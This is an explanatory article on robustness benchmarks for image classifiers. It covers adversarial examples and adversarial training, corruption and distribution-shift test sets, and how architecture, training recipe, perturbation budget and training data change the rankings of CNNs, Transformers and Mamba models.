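# Why robustness benchmarks for vision models go out of date, and why adversarial tests alone miss natural distribution shifts

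## What robustness benchmarks test

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "pineapple". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. Researchers usually judge them by clean accuracy, which is the share of test images a model classifies correctly when those images are unaltered and drawn the same way as the training images. Clean accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model handles pictures unlike those in its training set. Such pictures are common because cameras shake, fog obscures scenes, people photograph things from odd angles, and people occasionally tamper with images. A robustness benchmark is a standard test of how well models classify images despite such changes.

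Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a school bus. At least three quite different changes can make it fail.

Someone with access to a vision model can compute a faint pattern of noise and add it to a photograph of a bus. A person still sees a bus, but the model's answer changes. In the best-known demonstration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), noise too weak to notice made the network GoogLeNet classify a panda as a gibbon.

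An image-processing program can also blur the photograph to imitate a camera that moved during the exposure. The blur does not depend on which model is being tested.

A robustness test can also change the angle from which an object is photographed. In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) tested ResNet-50, a very widely used network, on a bus (presumably a toy) standing on white paper. ResNet-50 recognised the bus from an ordinary angle with 65% confidence. The team then used an algorithm to search for an angle that would fool the network, and filmed the bus from roughly that angle. ResNet-50 misclassified all 100 frames they took from the video, and labelled the bus "harmonica" in the published examples.

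### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark ranks a pool of models using a scoring rule and a set of test inputs or, for computed noise, an attack that generates them. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced one example, ImageNet-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It is built from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, with 1,281,167 images for training and 50,000 for testing according to *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025).

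Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 kinds of corruption, at five strengths each, to ImageNet's validation images, the usual test set, producing 75 altered versions of each image. Most of the corruptions imitate a specific problem, such as grain in low light, a lens out of focus, frost on a window or the blocky artefacts of JPEG compression. The main comparison covers seven networks trained only on clean images. To score a network on one corruption, they added up its error rates over the five strengths and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 ratios, expressed as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7. SqueezeNet, a small network, scored 104.4, worse than AlexNet, although it made slightly fewer errors on clean images (41.8% against 43.5%).

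Each part of a benchmark can go out of date separately. Test images stop being unfamiliar once training sets include similar pictures. When researchers devise better attacks, an old score overstates a model's resistance. A scoring rule may saturate, meaning that the benchmark no longer reliably separates the best models.

The models tested go out of date most visibly. All seven networks in that 2019 comparison are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across an image and combine neighbouring details into larger patterns, layer by layer. Vision Transformers, which spread after 2020, cut the image into patches and use self-attention to combine information from patches that may be far apart. Test sets change more slowly than models. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), which studies how to predict when a classifier is wrong, tests two Transformers, ViT and Swin, alongside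 ResNet-50 and the newer CNN ConvNeXt, but the ImageNet variants it uses date from 2019 and 2020.

### Adversarial examples

The noise in the first bus picture comes out of an optimisation. An adversarial example is an image altered by a small perturbation computed to make a model err. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), who introduced a benchmark called ARES-Bench in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, write the attacker's problem as

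$$x^{adv} = \underset{\hat{x}:\ \|\hat{x}-x\|_p \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\ \mathcal{L}(\hat{x}, y)$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $y$ its correct label. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ rises as the model's output moves away from $y$. Training lowers the loss, while the attacker looks for the altered image $\hat{x}$ that raises it most. The condition underneath keeps $\hat{x}$ close to $x$. The norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of the change, and the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ caps it. With $p = \infty$, the norm is the largest change to any single colour value in the image. With $p = 2$, it is straight-line distance, so an attacker can concentrate most of the allowed change in a few pixels.

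A common budget is $\epsilon = 4/255$ in the $p = \infty$ norm. Digital photographs usually store each pixel as three colour values, whole numbers from 0 to 255. Software rescales these values to between 0 and 1, so one step equals 1/255. The attacker may therefore change every colour value by at most four steps, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124. This budget is still used, for example in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), which reports tests of medical image classifiers.

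Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simple explanation for how a change of four steps in 255 could overturn a confident answer. A linear model multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. This increase can be large even when $\epsilon$ is tiny, because a colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values. Random noise of the same strength changes the sum much less because its effects mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear in this way, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same reasoning to apply, and the attack they built on it worked.

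That attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes how the loss would respond to a slight rise in each colour value, then moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used a stronger version, projected gradient descent, which takes several smaller steps and brings the image back within the budget after each one. Both are white-box attacks, which need access to the model's internals. An attacker without that access can compute the noise on a different model and try it on the target, and this succeeds often enough that ARES-Bench includes five such attacks.

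Benchmarks report robust accuracy, the share of test images a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. The score can't be interpreted without knowing both. It is an upper estimate, because the attack may not find the worst permitted image. The usual choice is AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. It also supplies the scores on RobustBench, the most widely used adversarial benchmark according to *VanillaBench* (2026).

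### Adversarial training

The main defence is to train on the attacks. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples against the model as it learns and uses them as training images. Mądry and colleagues gave the method its standard form, a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\ \max_{\hat{x}:\ \|\hat{x}-x\|_p\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}(\hat{x},y;w)\right]$$

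The inner maximum is the attacker's problem again, now against a model with weights $w$. The outer minimum is the training problem of finding weights that minimize the loss on those worst-case images, averaged over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. In practice, for each batch of images, the trainer attacks the model with its current weights, then updates the weights on the altered images, so the noise changes as the model does.

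Early results showed that tailoring the perturbations to the model matters. On handwritten digits, with a much larger perturbation budget than 4/255, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training cut a network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2%.

The method takes a lot of computation, since every attack step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. For ImageNet, Liu and colleagues cut the attack to three steps at $\epsilon = 4/255$, and even then ran it on only four families of architecture. In the thesis *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, Modas (2022) notes that clean accuracy may also drop, and that the resistance extends mostly to the kind of perturbation used in training. This second limitation is to be expected from the formula.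 As Mądry and colleagues point out, a model with an inner loss close to zero would be safe from every perturbation within the budget, but the formula doesn't constrain how the model handles larger changes, such as those from walking round a bus, which changes most pixels by far more than 4/255.

### Natural and synthetic shifts

Blur calls for a different measurement from tailored noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as

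$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\,P_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

This definition measures how often the classifier $f$ is still right after a corruption $c$ is applied to an image. Ideally, each corruption is drawn from the set $C$ as often as it occurs in the world. The result is average-case performance under changes chosen without regard to the model, whereas robust accuracy measures performance under the worst permitted change for a particular model. ImageNet-C only approximates the definition because it gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, even though frosted glass is surely rarer than poor light.

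Corruptions are one kind of distribution shift, the general term for a difference between training and test images. Researchers call an image out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike a model's training data, so the label depends on the model. For example, a pencil sketch is OOD for a network trained only on photographs, but not for one whose training data included thousands of drawings.

Eight variants of ImageNet's test set recur in this literature:

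- ImageNetV2: new photographs, for which Recht and colleagues repeated ImageNet's own collection procedure.
- ObjectNet: 50,000 photographs from crowd workers, with controls on background, rotation and viewpoint, as *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes it.
- ImageNet-A: 7,500 unmodified photographs in 200 categories, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept because ResNet-50 models misclassified them.
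- ImageNet-R: 30,000 artistic renditions of objects from 200 categories, new in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020).
- ImageNet-Sketch: 50,000 black-and-white sketches from Google Image searches, which first appeared in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019).
- ImageNet-C: validation photographs with algorithmic noise, blur, weather or digital artefacts.
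- Stylized-ImageNet: ImageNet pictures after style transfer, an algorithm that repaints their textures, as a test of whether a model recognises shapes.
- ImageNet-V: 10,000 computer renderings of 100 objects, from viewpoints that Dong and colleagues had found to mislead ResNet-50.

Researchers differ on which of these count as natural. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use the word only for test sets of unmodified images. They call a shift synthetic if someone modified existing images to test robustness, which includes corruptions, style transfer and adversarial examples. Liu and colleagues use "natural robustness" for all robustness that isn't adversarial, so fog that an algorithm has drawn over a photograph counts as natural. They reason that this kind of noise has natural causes, such as weather or a damaged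 sensor.

The table compares their classification with how the images were actually produced. The last column gives their results for an ordinary ResNet-50, which was 75.9% accurate on the original validation images.

| Test set | Category in ARES-Bench | Kind of image | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | same distribution as ImageNet | unmodified photographs | 63.3% |
| ObjectNet | real-world OOD | unmodified photographs | 17.9% |
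| ImageNet-A | real-world OOD | unmodified photographs | 0.1% |
| ImageNet-R | real-world OOD | found artworks and other renditions | 35.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | synthesized OOD | found sketches | 23.0% |
| ImageNet-V | real-world OOD | computer renderings | 12.5% |
| ImageNet-C | synthesized OOD | edited photographs | (mean corruption error 76.7) |
| Stylized-ImageNet | synthesized OOD | edited photographs | 7.4% |

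Two entries look wrong. The sketches aren't synthetic, since people drew them and a search engine found them. ImageNet-V contains no photographs and doesn't fit easily into either of Taori and colleagues' two categories. ImageNetV2 is less clear. Liu and colleagues treat it as more of the same data, but ResNet-50 loses over 12 points on it, and Taori and colleagues count it as a natural shift.

This grouping matters because ARES-Bench also reports one average per model across ten image sets. Three of the ten are the original validation images, the same images with corrected labels, and ImageNetV2. These three account for about two thirds of ResNet-50's average of 34.1. A model can therefore raise its "natural robustness" average by improving on ordinary photographs or simulated noise without getting better at unfamiliar viewpoints. Taori and colleagues' definition is narrower and easier to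 apply. Recent work such as *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) similarly groups ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A under natural shifts.

### Two complaints about existing benchmarks

Liu and colleagues built ARES-Bench, which appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in a journal in 2025, to address two complaints about existing benchmarks. The first is that some "can hardly keep up with the state-of-the-art", because new models arrive so quickly that published results go out of date. The second is that most focus on adversarial robustness and rarely test natural shifts alongside it, so they cannot show how the two are related. A model that ranks high on an adversarial leaderboard may still fail to recognize a bus seen from behind.

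Being out of date and relying too heavily on adversarial tests are separate problems, so adding new models promptly wouldn't fix the second. That problem is clearest in RobustBench, which mainly runs AutoAttack on adversarially trained models. RobustART, an earlier benchmark, largely avoids it by testing dozens of architectures on both attacks and out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Liu and colleagues instead criticize RobustART for using too few OOD test sets and for giving all its models matching training settings, which made comparisons clean but left out the strongest models.

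Researchers first tested image changes and adversarial examples separately on classifiers, and the separation continues in benchmarks for models that process images and text together. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of these newer models, describes some benchmarks that corrupt or restyle the images and others that focus on adversarial or counterfactual examples. ARES-Bench, by contrast, runs both kinds of test on the same 55 models, using ten image sets and eight attacks. But the newest architecture it tests, ConvNeXt, dates from 2022, so ARES-Bench is open to the criticism that it is out of date.

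## How new architectures and training methods overturn a benchmark's verdicts

Since Vision Transformers appeared, researchers have argued over whether they are more robust than CNNs, and published three different answers within about two years. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and van Dijk (2021) found that Transformers were no more robust than CNNs to white-box attacks. In *Robust ART*, the paper behind the RobustART benchmark, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) found Transformers more robust to adversarial noise and CNNs more robust to natural noise. In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported that the newest CNNs roughly matched the best Transformers on both kinds of noise.

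These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the three groups attacked their models with different perturbation budgets, trained them differently and had different architectures to choose from. Any of these differences can reverse a ranking.

### The perturbation budget

Mahmood and colleagues ran six white-box attacks, each on 1,000 images. The Transformers classified no images correctly under two of the attacks and fewer than 6% under two others, including projected gradient descent. Tests this hard can't rank models, because nearly every model scores close to zero.

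Tang and colleagues used attack budgets of 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255, the smallest being half of one colour step. Against the worst of several attacks, ViT-B/16, a mid-sized Vision Transformer, still classified 22.3% of images correctly at 0.5/255, but its accuracy fell to 0.06% at 2/255 and zero at 8/255. The ranking of models also changed with the budget. Under projected gradient descent, the Transformer DeiT was more accurate than the CNN ResNeXt at 0.5/255 but less accurate at 2/255.

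Liu and colleagues attribute the whole disagreement to these budgets. Tang and colleagues, who knew of the earlier result, argued instead that other groups had trained their Transformers and CNNs unequally and tested too few kinds of noise. The budget explains well why every model in a study might score near zero, but it doesn't rule out the training explanation. Neither group reran the other's study with only one thing changed, so both explanations could be partly right.

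A robustness curve avoids having to pick one budget. Dong, Fu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (2020), proposed plotting a model's accuracy against every budget up to some maximum. For each image $i$, the tester looks for $\epsilon_i^{*}$, the smallest budget at which the attack fools the model. If the model gets the unaltered image wrong, $\epsilon_i^{*}$ is zero. The curve for $N$ images is then

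$$\mathrm{Acc}(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\epsilon_i^{*}>\epsilon\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the image survives a budget of $\epsilon$ and 0 if it doesn't.

A binary search finds $\epsilon_i^{*}$ in few attempts. Suppose the maximum is 16/255. The tester first attacks at 8/255. If that attack succeeds, the threshold is at most 8/255, so the tester tries 4/255 next. If 4/255 fails, the threshold lies between 4/255 and 8/255, and the tester tries 6/255. Each attempt halves the interval, so six attempts locate the threshold to within 0.25/255. Trying every budget at that spacing would take 64 attempts.

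The search assumes that if an attack works at one perturbation budget, it also works at any larger one. This is true of a perfect attacker, since a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. Real attacks sometimes miss perturbations that would work, so the curve is an approximation.

Dong and colleagues found curves that cross. They tested eight models on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories, and compared standard adversarial training with a variant called TRADES. TRADES trains a model $f$ to minimise

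$$\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\hat{x})\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image $x$. The second measures how much the model's output probabilities change when the attacker replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, TRADES scored 56.8% against 48.3% under an iterative attack much like projected gradient descent. It was still ahead at $\epsilon = 0.05$, or about 13/255, but behind at 0.15, or about 38/255. A change of 38 steps is easy to see, so this reversal may matter little in practice.

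The crossing in ARES-Bench happens at budgets that researchers do use. It concerns two versions of ResNet-152, a deep CNN. Liu and colleagues trained one themselves at 4/255. The other, from an earlier group, has extra blocks that smooth the network's internal features, and that group trained it against larger perturbations. Under AutoAttack at 4/255 the smoothed version has 41.0% robust accuracy against 46.7% for the ordinary one. At 8/255 the order reverses. (The main text of the ARES-Bench paper gives the larger training budget as 16/255 and an appendix gives 8/255. Dong and colleagues also list 16/255 for the smoothing method.)

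A leaderboard fixed at 4/255 would therefore rank the smoothed network lower partly because its developers prepared it for a harder test. A curve of accuracy against perturbation budget shows this, but it requires several attacks per image. It doesn't settle which model is better, because someone still has to decide which budgets matter, and each curve covers only one attack and one norm.

### Aligned recipes and best recipes

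A training recipe is how researchers train a model once they have chosen the architecture and images, including the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), the number of passes through the data, and data augmentation (random changes to the training images). Recipes for Transformers usually include heavy augmentation, while those for older CNNs often don't. To remove this difference, Tang and colleagues trained 49 architectures with the same light augmentation, the same learning-rate schedule and at most 100 passes through ImageNet. The top five models against AutoAttack were then all Transformers, and the top five on ImageNet-C were all CNNs.

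Comparing designs under an aligned recipe can't show which is better in general, because the recipe may suit one of them. ViT-B/16 reached only 66.7% clean accuracy under the aligned recipe, compared with 76.3% for ResNet-50. When Tang and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 with a recipe designed for Vision Transformers, its clean accuracy rose to 75.1%. Its ImageNet-C score, where higher is better, rose from 30.0 to 41.5, compared with 41.4 for ResNet-50 under the aligned recipe.

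The CNN's large lead on corruptions disappears once the Transformer gets suitable training. "CNNs are more robust to natural noise" therefore looks like a finding about one training recipe. The better training doesn't put the Transformer ahead, though, since ResNet-50 also improves with better augmentation (to 44.3 with AugMix).

The alignment was also incomplete. Tang and colleagues trained the CNNs with the optimiser SGD and the Transformers with AdamW, because Transformers fail to train properly with SGD. In their experiments, switching to AdamW made ResNets less robust in most tests, but it nearly doubled the score of MobileNetV3, a small CNN, against projected gradient descent attacks (from 11.4 to 21.6). Some of the measured difference between CNNs and Transformers may therefore come from the optimiser.

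Liu and colleagues took the opposite approach and looked for a strong result from each design. Their results help readers find the available model that is hardest to fool, but reveal less about why it wins, because the models differ in several ways. They trained the CNN ConvNeXt with the same recipe as their Transformers, including AdamW and 300 passes through the data, but trained ResNets with SGD and 95 passes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which studies four robust ImageNet models, likewise notes that the ResNet among them had a shorter, SGD-based schedule. Comparing ConvNeXt with Swin, a Transformer, therefore mostly isolates the effect of architecture, whereas a difference between ConvNeXt and a ResNet could also come from the training recipe.

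Liu and colleagues tested how much the training recipe alone affects robustness by adversarially training Swin-S, the small version of Swin, several times and changing one part of the recipe at a time. The scores below are for AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Recipe for Swin-S | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No extras | 73.9% | 48.7% |
| Add RandAugment (random changes such as shearing or altered contrast) | 74.5% | 49.7% |
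| Add Mixup (blends pairs of images and their labels) | 76.4% | 54.9% |
| Add label smoothing (makes the target labels less than fully certain) | 76.9% | 55.4% |
| Add weight averaging (keeps a running average of the weights) | 76.6% | 55.6% |

The full training recipe raised Swin-S's robust accuracy by 6.9 points with no change to the architecture, the source images or the attack. Without the recipe's extras, Swin-S would rank just below XCiT-L, a Transformer nearly four times its size that scored 49.6% in the same benchmark, but with them it beats XCiT-L by six points. How robust Swin appears in a benchmark therefore depends heavily on which version is tested.

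Mixup accounts for 5.2 of the 6.9 points. Liu and colleagues think it helps because adversarial training easily overfits to particular patterns of attack, and blended images make that harder. The other steps are individually too small to be reliable, given the number of test images. Weight decay, a standard technique that penalises large weights, lowered the score from 55.4% to 53.7% at the strongest setting they tried.

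Pretraining on other data had mixed effects. Swin-B, the next size up, scored 57.3% when trained from scratch and 57.4% when pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of 14 million images. A ViT-B that started from the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, scored 42.8%, worse than the 49.7% of a ViT-B trained from scratch.

Advice about training recipes may not carry over from normal to adversarial training. Tang and colleagues found that augmentation reduced normally trained models' resistance to the worst attack in most cases, but in the Swin-S experiment the same kind of technique produced the largest improvement. The ranking of architectures also changes. Among normally trained models, Tang and colleagues found Swin less resistant to adversarial noise than plain Vision Transformers (ViTs), and Liu and colleagues found the plain ViT the most resistant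 to large perturbations of those they tested. After adversarial training, Swin-B beats ViT-B by 7.6 points.

### Newer designs

ConvNeXt is a CNN with design features taken from Transformers. It first cuts the image into patches, uses larger filters than a ResNet, and has fewer activation and normalisation layers between its filters. Swin is a Transformer that resembles a CNN in that it applies self-attention within small windows and merges patches from stage to stage, so later layers process larger parts of the image. The table gives Liu and colleagues' AutoAttack results at 4/255 for some of their adversarially trained models.

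| Model | Kind | Parameters (millions) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | CNN | 57 | 46.7% |
| XCiT-L | Transformer | 180 | 49.6% |
| ViT-B | Transformer | 83 | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | CNN | 84 | 56.8% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 84 | 57.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 189 | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 187 | 62.3% |

Adding ConvNeXt, a CNN, to a comparison of ResNet-152, ViT-B and XCiT-L breaks the pattern of Transformers being ahead. Among the three models with about 84 million parameters, the CNN is within half a point of Swin-B, while the two Transformers are 7.6 points apart. A model's particular design and training are a much better guide to its robustness here than whether it is a CNN or a Transformer.

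Swin-L beats XCiT-L, the strongest RobustBench model that Liu and colleagues used for comparison, by 12.7 points. Architecture explains only part of that gap. Another group trained XCiT-L with its own training recipe, and the Swin-S experiment shows that a recipe can account for about half of a gap this size.

Liu and colleagues credit ConvNeXt's success to features it shares with Transformers, namely patches, larger filters and thinned-out layers. This is plausible, but ARES-Bench never changes those features one at a time, and it also trained its ResNets with a different recipe. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) complicate the point about patches. When they replaced the patch-cutting step with a short stack of convolutions, their adversarially trained models coped better with perturbations measured by norms not used in training.

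Findings about depth are also hard to apply to newer generations of models. Tang and colleagues sampled hundreds of variants of ResNet and MobileNetV3 and found that adding layers to the last stage improved adversarial robustness. Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, however, have most of their layers in the third of four stages and very few in the last. Liu and colleagues see this as consistent with other research in which a smaller last stage helped. Neither finding refutes the other, because they come from different architectures and training methods. But a designer who followed the older result would have moved away from the layer layout used by the best models in ARES-Bench.

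### How much a two-point lead means

Swin-L leads ConvNeXt-L by 2.2 points. Attacks are slow to run, so Liu and colleagues used 1,000 randomly chosen validation images instead of the whole set. A score $p$ measured on $n$ images has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.623\times 0.377}{1000}}\approx 0.015$$

The standard error is about 1.5 points for Swin-L and nearly the same for ConvNeXt-L, so a 95% interval extends about three points either side of each score. If the two models had been tested on separate random samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, as large as the lead.

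Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L were probably tested on the same 1,000 images, which makes the comparison more precise, because only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect it. Swin-L got 22 more right than ConvNeXt-L. By McNemar's test, the usual test for paired results, that lead is statistically significant at the 5% level only if there are no more than about 126 such images. The published results give only each model's total, not the number of images on which they differed.

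Other results suggest that Swin may have a small real advantage. It also leads at the two smaller sizes, by 1.3 and 0.5 points, and at all three sizes when the attack uses the $p=2$ norm, though by at most 1.2 points. These tests aren't independent, since they probably reuse the same images. A second training run could also shift either score. The best CNN and the best Transformer in ARES-Bench seem to be close, but it's hard to say which is ahead.

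Scores also change when someone else measures them. RobustBench gives Swin-L 59.56% at the same budget, nearly three points below Liu and colleagues' figure but still just inside the interval. Processing choices can also change rankings. In May 2022, RobustBench removed an unnecessary resizing step from its ImageNet-C evaluation, and the top two models swapped places.

ConvNeXt-L and ViT-L, both pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, tie for the highest score on Liu and colleagues' average for natural robustness, at 57.4. Without the three sets of ordinary photographs, ViT-L averages 46.2 and ConvNeXt-L 45.8. The gaps are larger on some individual datasets, with ViT-L 5.2 points better on Stylized-ImageNet and ConvNeXt-L 3.7 points better on ImageNet-A.

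The tie also depends on the pre-training. When both models are trained on standard ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-L averages 51.0 and ViT-L 35.4, so a benchmark without pre-trained models would have ranked the CNN well ahead. Fourteen million images is no longer a large training set, since the models in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) were trained on datasets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images.

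### The dispute since 2023

The broadest recent comparison, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), favours CNNs. It adapts 40 pre-trained models to six small datasets, five of everyday subjects such as flowers, cars and pets, and one of satellite images. It uses two versions of adversarial training, standard and TRADES, both with a perturbation budget of 4/255. It tests the models on clean images, common corruptions such as blur and snow, and AutoAttack under three norms.

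A ConvNeXt-B with ordinary supervised pre-training and TRADES came first overall. Its accuracies over the 30 combinations of dataset and test sum to 19.79, an average of 66%. CNNs also came first on all six datasets. Two versions of CoAtNet, a hybrid with both convolution and self-attention, came second and third overall.

This study instead tunes the training settings separately for each combination of model and method, so a Transformer doesn't have to use settings that suit a CNN. Models that need more computation to train may still get less tuning, because the researchers capped total computation and not the number of trials.

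The study found that CNNs and hybrids gained more from TRADES than from standard adversarial training, while Transformers did about equally well with either. For ARES-Bench, Liu and colleagues trained their own models with the standard method, so the small gap they found between Swin and ConvNeXt might have closed or reversed under TRADES. The 2025 results can't confirm this because they come from much smaller datasets.

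The ranking of pre-training methods depends on how much retraining follows. After 50 passes through the new data, the best adversarially pre-trained model ranked ninth. After five passes, or when the researchers retrained only the last layer, adversarially pre-trained models took the top three places.

These findings weaken the expectation that self-attention makes a model more robust whatever the task, but they don't overturn the ImageNet results for large models. The 2025 study only covers models up to 90 million parameters, about half the size of Swin-L, and suggests that Transformers may do better at larger scales.

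Meanwhile an architecture of a third kind has joined the comparison. Mamba is a sequence model that does without self-attention. A Transformer compares every image patch with every other, so the work grows with the square of the number of patches. Mamba reads patches one after another and keeps a running summary:

$$h_t=\bar{A}\,h_{t-1}+\bar{B}\,x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the current patch, $h_t$ is the summary of the patches so far, $\bar{A}$ sets how fast old information fades, and $\bar{B}$ sets what enters the summary. Mamba adjusts $\bar{A}$ and $\bar{B}$ to the input. An image has no natural reading order, so the vision version scans it along four paths and combines the results.

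In *CLIMP*, Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) built a CLIP-style model entirely from Mamba components and compared it with Transformer versions trained on the same 12 million image–caption pairs. The Mamba model averaged 35.2% over five ImageNet variants, while the best Transformer averaged 33.2%.

The lead is narrower than the averages suggest. Shabtay and colleagues also tested a model with Mamba-2, a later version of the architecture. It beat the best Transformer by 9.7 points on ImageNet-O, which tests whether models notice objects from outside ImageNet's categories, but the Transformer was slightly ahead on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch. Without ImageNet-O, the published scores average 31.6% for the Mamba-2 model and 31.5% for the Transformer. The two models also have different text components, so differences in their scores may not come from the image architecture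 alone. These results concern natural shifts. For adversarial noise, Shabtay and colleagues cite earlier work in which Mamba-based classifiers failed in different ways from Vision Transformers. ARES-Bench's pool contains no Mamba-based models.

The ARES-Bench models have remained competitive on adversarial robustness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* examined the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models on RobustBench in February 2025. Seven were Liu and colleagues' ConvNeXt or Swin models, or models that other researchers had built on them. The best scores on that leaderboard are now in the low 60s. In *VanillaBench*, which covers 30 of the leaderboard's ImageNet models, scores range from roughly 26% to 64% at 4/255, with a mean of 46.7%. Models outside the leaderboard may do better. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang (2024) cites the success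 of Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L as a promising sign for training at larger scale.

Whether Transformers or CNNs are more robust still depends on the dataset. Swin-L, a Transformer, came out ahead on ImageNet, but the most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* is a CNN from the WideResNet family, with 75.28% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255. Other WideResNets make up much of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list. One likely reason is that Transformers need more training images than CIFAR-10 provides.

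## How larger training sets make the test images familiar

Extra training data can do more than help Transformers. It can also change what a robustness test measures, even though no test image changes.

The networks that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested in 2019 had learned from ImageNet's training photographs, which people had selected and checked, and which rarely showed heavy blur, noise or JPEG damage. To recognise a blurred school bus, a network had to apply what it had learned from sharp images to a kind of picture that was rare in its training data. Many newer models learn from collections such as LAION-400M, about 400 million captioned images that an automated crawl gathered from the web. These include photographs blurred by shaky hands and repeatedly compressed files. A model trained on them may recognise the blurred bus because its training data included similar pictures.

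A model's ImageNet-C score can rise because the model generalises better or because its training data included similar corruptions, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, likewise warns that any broadly trained model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its training data.

The two kinds of training set differ in degree, since real photographs always contain some blur and grain. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) compared models trained on real images with models trained on AI-generated ones. Under shot noise, the grain that comes from too little light, a ResNet-50 trained on real images kept 70% of its clean accuracy, while one trained on AI-generated images kept 12%. The second model was also much less accurate on clean images, so the comparison is rough. But when two Vision Transformers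 with a smaller gap in clean accuracy were compared, the one trained on real images again kept more of its accuracy, 75% against 57%.

### Augmentations that resemble the test

Researchers can use data augmentation to make a test familiar without collecting new images. They usually leave out ImageNet-C's own corruptions to keep the test fair, but Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this precaution isn't enough. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 without motion blur, then tested them on motion-blurred images. Augmentations that changed colours didn't help, but those that overlaid shifted copies of an image helped a lot, because overlaid copies look like blur.

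To measure this resemblance, they represented each image transform $t$ by $f(t)$, the average change it causes in a trained network's internal features. The distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then

$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\ \big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|$$

where $A$ is a large random sample of the scheme's augmentations and $c$ ranges over random versions of the corruption. Because of the minimum, only the closest augmentation counts, however rarely the scheme produces it. Across 512 augmentation schemes, this distance predicted error well on 12 of the 15 corruptions, with rank correlations above 0.6. The distance between the two averages predicted error poorly.

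Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) in varying proportions. Error on impulse noise stayed low unless the mixture contained almost none of it. If web-scale training works the same way, a small share of blurred photographs would be enough to make blur familiar.

They then built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C̄ (read "C-bar"). They picked the ten corruptions least like ImageNet-C's from 30 new ones, and set their strength so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error on both benchmarks (58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on ImageNet-C̄). Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, cut the error to 49.3% on ImageNet-C but only to 56.6% on ImageNet-C̄. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each image, cut it to 49.2% and 52.4%. The two methods helped about equally on ImageNet-C,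 but AugMix kept more than half of its improvement on the new corruptions, while Patch Gaussian kept about an eighth.

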